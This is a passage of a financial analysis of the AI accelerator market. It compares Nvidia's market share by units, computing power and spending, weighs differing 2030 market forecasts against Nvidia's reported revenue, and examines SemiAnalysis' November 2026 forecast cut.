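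Bloomberg named no source for the 90%. The figure appears in a passage on AMD and Intel, which sell chips to anyone, so it makes most sense as a share of that open market. The article also said Broadcom expected to sell $56 billion of custom AI chips in 2026, or about $14 billion a quarter. Analysts expected Nvidia's revenue for the latest quarter to be $92 billion, and AMD's data-center revenue was $6.7 billion. Nvidia's share is 93% of the combined revenue of Nvidia and AMD, but 82% if Broadcom's custom chips are included. These percentages are rough because the amounts include some products other than AI chips.

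Epoch AI's data for the first three quarters of 2025 give both figures for the same set of chips. The shares in the table are calculated from its estimates for five companies.

| Measure | Nvidia | AMD | Google and Amazon | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 43% | 4% | 45% | 8% |
| Computing power | 62% | 5% | 29% | 4% |
| Spending | 77% | 3% | 11% | 8% |
| Spending, without Google's and Amazon's chips | 87% | 4% | – | 9% |

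Nvidia had less than half of the chips and about three-fifths of the computing power. It also received close to 90% of the money spent on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. The table uses an early estimate of Amazon's shipments, which Epoch AI lowered after Amazon disclosed its own total. With the lower estimate, Nvidia's share rises to about 47% of chips, 65% of computing power and 79% of spending. The table's last row does not change. Epoch AI does not cover every company, and most of its estimates could be off by half in either direction, so differences of a few points mean little.

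Mixing these measures can make Nvidia's decline look much steeper than anyone has forecast. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to have 35% of high-end accelerators in 2027, measured in units. Its growth rates imply a unit share of about 49% in 2026, so the fall it forecasts is 14 points, in a year when Nvidia would ship 18% more chips. Comparing the 35% with Bloomberg's 90%, which isn't a share of units, would suggest a fall of 55 points within a year.

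## How large the market becomes, and how the forecasts have fared

Public estimates of the AI chip market in 2030 range from Omdia's $286 billion to $1.4 trillion, excluding forecasts that newer editions have replaced. Advisor Perspectives attributes the higher figure to Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, which sells GPUs. The estimates don't all cover the same products. Yole Group's *Generative AI at the Core of a $372 Billion Data Center Processor* (2025), for example, includes non-AI processors.

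| Forecaster | Published | Target year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | August 2025 | 2030 | $286 billion | GPUs, custom ASICs, ASSPs, FPGAs for AI, CPUs with AI hardware |
| TechInsights | May 2025 | 2030 | $457 billion | AI accelerators and AI CPUs |
| TechInsights | January 2026 | 2030 | Over $800 billion | AI accelerators and AI CPUs |
| Yole Group | 2025 | 2030 | $372 billion | All data-center processors, including ordinary CPUs and networking chips |
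| Yole Group | 2026 | 2031 | $656 billion | Data-center CPUs, GPUs, AI ASICs and FPGAs |
| SemiAnalysis | November 2, 2026 | 2030 | $1,530 billion | AI accelerators |
| SemiAnalysis | November 13, 2026 | 2030 | $923 billion | AI accelerators |
| AMD (a seller's estimate) | Reported August 2026 | 2030 | $1,400 billion | AI accelerators |

### Differences in what the forecasts count

The market total in Yole's 2025 edition is $86 billion higher than Omdia's for the same year. About two-thirds of the gap is due to Yole counting more types of chips: $35.6 billion of server CPUs, $17.7 billion of chips that handle network traffic, $4.2 billion of cryptocurrency mining chips and $1.5 billion of FPGAs. Without that $59 billion, Yole's total for GPUs and AI ASICs is about $313 billion, 9% more than Omdia's total.

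TechInsights counts nearly the same chips as Omdia. Its May 2025 edition divides its 2030 forecast of $457 billion into $342 billion for GPUs, $104 billion for ASICs and $12 billion for CPUs, so leaving out the CPUs would hardly narrow the gap. The two firms also start from similar sales in 2025, $220 billion for TechInsights and $207 billion for Omdia, so almost all of the difference between their 2030 forecasts comes from the growth they expect.

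In November 2025, Su expected the market to exceed $1 trillion by 2030, according to Creative Strategies' *The Semiconductor Gigacycle*, but that figure included CPUs and networking. Su's $1.4 trillion estimate, which Bloomberg reported nine months later, covers only accelerators. If both descriptions are accurate, Su raised the estimate by up to 40% while narrowing its scope.

Gartner (2026) uses the broadest measure, which includes memory, networking and power-management chips. It expects AI data centers to account for 36.5% of the world's $1.6 trillion in chip revenue in 2026, or almost $570 billion. It expects that share to pass 53% by 2030, but its public totals stop at 2027.

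Firms can disagree even about past years. For 2024, Yole put GPU sales at $101 billion and TechInsights put them at $129 billion. Some of the difference may be because TechInsights counts accelerator cards, which carry memory and other parts as well as the processor. Yole's 2026 edition separates out revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that manufacturers package with AI processors.

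### Differences in expected growth

Omdia's 2025 edition implies growth of just under 7% a year, while TechInsights' January 2026 edition gives 35%. The two rates start from different years. Omdia's runs from 2025, after the market had grown by two-thirds in a year, and TechInsights' almost certainly runs from 2024. Growth of 35% a year to $800 billion in 2030 implies a 2024 market of about $132 billion. TechInsights' May 2025 edition, with a rate of 23% and a total of $457 billion, implies the same 2024 figure.

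| Annual growth to 2030 | From 2024 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia, August 2025 | 15% | 7% |
| TechInsights, January 2026 | 35% | about 30% |

TechInsights expects the number of units to grow by only 18% a year. The rest of the growth has to come from revenue per unit, which would rise by about 14% a year and more than double by 2030. If revenue per unit stayed at its 2024 level, the same number of units would bring in about $360 billion, much closer to Omdia's forecast. Some of the increase in revenue per unit would reflect larger chips with more memory, rather than Nvidia and others charging more for the same product.

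In its 2026 edition, Yole expects the market to grow 51% a year from $215 billion in 2025 to $488 billion in 2027, and then less than 8% a year to $656 billion in 2031. The later rate is close to Omdia's, but Yole's slowdown starts two years later, from a market more than twice as large.

### The forecasts against Nvidia's sales

Omdia's 2024 forecast for 2029 lasted only a year, and the 2025 edition has fared little better. Fortune (2026) gives Nvidia's data-center revenue as $75.2 billion for the quarter to April 2026 and $89 billion for the quarter to July. Adding the $107.6 billion for the quarter to October brings the nine-month total to $271.8 billion, 95% of what Omdia expected the whole market to be worth in 2030.

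Omdia counts chips, however, and Nvidia's data-center revenue includes networking equipment. *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of the company's November 2025 call, puts networking at $8.2 billion out of $51 billion, or 16%. That left about $43 billion for compute, Nvidia's category for processors and the systems around them. TechInsights estimated the whole market at $58 billion for nearly the same three months, so Nvidia's compute revenue equaled about 74% of it. This is close to Nvidia's share of spending in Epoch AI's data, which suggests that compute revenue reasonably approximates what the forecasters count.

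Nvidia's networking revenue grew by 18% in the July 2026 quarter, the same rate as its total data-center revenue, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). If networking has stayed between 15% and 20% of that total, Nvidia's compute revenue was $217 billion to $231 billion over the nine months. At Omdia's average growth rate, the entire market would be about $221 billion for all of 2026.

Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, which has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer. If data centers again account for 93% of revenue, they will bring in about $393 billion over the fiscal year. Nvidia's compute revenue would then exceed $286 billion unless networking made up more than 27% of that total. Broadcom's custom chips would add an expected $56 billion.

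SemiAnalysis uses a different method, multiplying each chip's shipments by its price, and gets a similar market size. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model* covers 22 vendors, including Google (TPU) and Amazon (Trainium). It puts the 2026 market at $392 billion, according to 456X Semi-AI. The market has therefore very probably passed Omdia's 2030 figure four years early. Annual sales would now have to fall by about 27% by 2030 to match that figure.

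### Why so many forecasts were too low

Omdia's forecast was cautious for its time but not extreme. After Su's November 2025 presentation, Creative Strategies put the consensus for accelerators at $300 billion to $350 billion by 2029 or 2030. That range is also below SemiAnalysis' estimate for 2026.

Gartner's forecast missed by more. In 2024 Priestley expected data-center GPU revenue to reach just over $51 billion in 2028, and Nvidia's compute business now brings in that much revenue in less than two months. TechInsights raised its 2030 forecast by at least 75% in eight months. It also now expects the market to pass $500 billion in 2028 instead of 2029, citing Google's and Amazon's plans for more custom chips. Yole's two editions have different end years, but if growth is steady after 2027, the newer forecast would reach about $610 billion in 2030, compared with $372 billion in the earlier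 edition.

Forecasters of related markets also aimed too low. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* raises the firm's estimate of the 2026 memory market to 2.6 times the old one. In 2024, theCUBE Research forecast that a broad group of chip markets would approach $1 trillion by 2028. It now cites a forecast of $1.51 trillion in 2026 for a narrower group.

Omdia expected smaller models and greater efficiency to hold back demand. The sales figures can't show how much computing companies would have bought without those changes, but any savings were far too small to stop spending from doubling. Harrowell also argued that cheaper models would bring in more users, and this effect seems to have been much stronger than Omdia assumed. Nvidia's revenue from customers other than hyperscalers nearly tripled, which fits this explanation, though hyperscalers and AI labs rent some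 of the capacity those customers bought.

Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems will be a larger test of the efficiency argument. Nvidia claims that they produce tokens at one thirty-fifth of the cost of their predecessors. Production shipments began only in August 2026, so the systems can have had little effect on most of the year's sales. If the claim is roughly right, usage will have to grow enormously for customers to need as much hardware as they have planned.

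### Orders and spending plans for 2027

Nvidia does not forecast the slowdown that Omdia expected after 2026. In August 2026 the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028 and nearly matches calendar 2027. Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to even faster growth and that supply would remain a bottleneck for the whole period. Some investors had wondered whether Nvidia would withdraw the forecast after Huang's resignation, but in November the company raised it to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

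Customers' spending plans support this. Kress expected capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers to rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of more than 60%. Amazon plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by July 2028. These plans make it hard to believe that the chip market will grow by only 7% in 2027. The capital spending totals don't separate AI from other spending, so they don't show whether AI's share of data-center investment would peak in 2026, as Omdia predicted.

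Some of the expected growth reflects higher revenue per system rather than more systems. Nvidia estimates its revenue per gigawatt of data-center capacity at $25 billion with Blackwell chips and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which includes more of Nvidia's own products. Price increases will also take effect early in fiscal 2028. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments are promises to buy from its suppliers, not orders from customers. They show the company expects strong demand, but they would become a burden if demand weakened.

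Nvidia also helps fund some of its customers. It has invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs, and it expects labs that rely on its financial support to provide roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. Kress acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing. Nvidia argues that demand for the labs' products is real and that it could redirect the chips to other customers if a lab failed. Redirecting chips would work if one lab got into trouble, but much less well if many customers cut back at once.

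Lenders were already nervous about the neoclouds. In *AI*, an October newsletter article, Parekh (2026) reported that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN had fallen 15% to 20% in a week. CoreWeave's bonds were yielding more than 15%, a sign that investors saw a serious risk of not being repaid. Citing The Information, Parekh put Nvidia's guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers at up to $164.5 billion.

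### The SemiAnalysis cut

The strongest evidence for caution is that SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts on November 13, 2026, 11 days after its previous release. TMTPost's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元* gives the old and new amounts for 2028 and 2030. In the table below, the old amounts for 2027 and 2029 are calculated from the size of the cuts.

| Year | Earlier forecast | New forecast | Growth in the new forecast |
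|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Almost the same | $392 billion | – |
| 2027 | about $770 billion | $627 billion | 60% |
| 2028 | $1,040 billion | $758 billion | 21% |
| 2029 | about $1,350 billion | $796 billion | 5% |
| 2030 | $1,530 billion | $923 billion | 16% |

SemiAnalysis gave most weight to two causes. AI labs had added less recurring revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than before, so SemiAnalysis lowered its estimate of how much computing they could pay for. Lenders and shareholders had also become more reluctant to fund data centers, especially ones that no hyperscaler had agreed to use. SemiAnalysis is still more optimistic than most about the labs' revenue, but it argues that financing depends on what the average investor believes.

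The third cause was a delay to 5.8 gigawatts of American data-center capacity planned for late 2027 and early 2028, which 456X Semi-AI links to the outcome of the US midterm elections.

The slowdown that SemiAnalysis expects is close to the turning point Omdia had predicted for 2026, when demand for AI applications would begin to set the pace of investment. But SemiAnalysis does not attribute the slowdown to smaller or more efficient models, and it expects the market to grow by 60% first. Its new forecast for 2030 is still more than three times Omdia's.

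Most of the cut comes from lower prices. For 2030, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of spending by 40% but its forecast of the area of silicon in the chips by only 15%. In the new forecast, silicon area grows by 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029 while spending grows by 21% and 5%, so spending per unit of area falls by about a third in each year. TechInsights' forecast depends on revenue per unit rising. Both forecasts could be right only if the average chip became much larger.

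EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Nvidia's computing revenue by 22% for 2027, 39% for 2028, 56% for 2029 and 66% for 2030. It cut its forecast of Broadcom's custom chip revenue for 2026 to 2030 by only 11%, because of cheaper memory, and left the number of chips unchanged. Its outlook for Amazon's Trainium in 2027 and 2028 did not change either. Nvidia sells more to small neoclouds, whose funding is least secure, while Broadcom can guarantee its customers' borrowing.

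These percentages imply a rough upper limit of $313 billion for Nvidia's revenue in 2030. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of total spending that year by $607 billion. If the whole cut fell on Nvidia and equaled 66% of its previously forecast revenue, the forecast for Nvidia fell from about $920 billion to about $313 billion. The new figure would be a third of the market. It would also be no more than Nvidia's compute business is on course to earn in the current fiscal year, so Nvidia's revenue would not grow even though the market would more than double from 2026 to 2030.

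The calculation assumes that SemiAnalysis raised no other supplier's forecast and that Nvidia's part of accelerator spending fell by the same percentage as its computing revenue. Under these assumptions, GPUs could stay ahead of custom ASICs in revenue to 2032, as Omdia expects, only if AMD sold far more GPUs or much of the remaining money went to other kinds of chips.

Nvidia raised its own forecast four days after the cut, and its new forecast is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' even for 2027. Growth of 75% would take Nvidia's total revenue to about $740 billion, of which $550 billion to $590 billion would be data-center compute if the mix of products stayed the same. That would leave no more than about $75 billion of SemiAnalysis' $627 billion for all other suppliers combined, but Broadcom alone expects $56 billion in 2026, and its AI chip business is more than doubling. Nvidia's compute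 revenue includes CPUs, which could account for tens of billions of dollars of the overlap, but probably either Nvidia's forecast is too high or SemiAnalysis' is too low. Nvidia's results for the year to January 2028 should show which.
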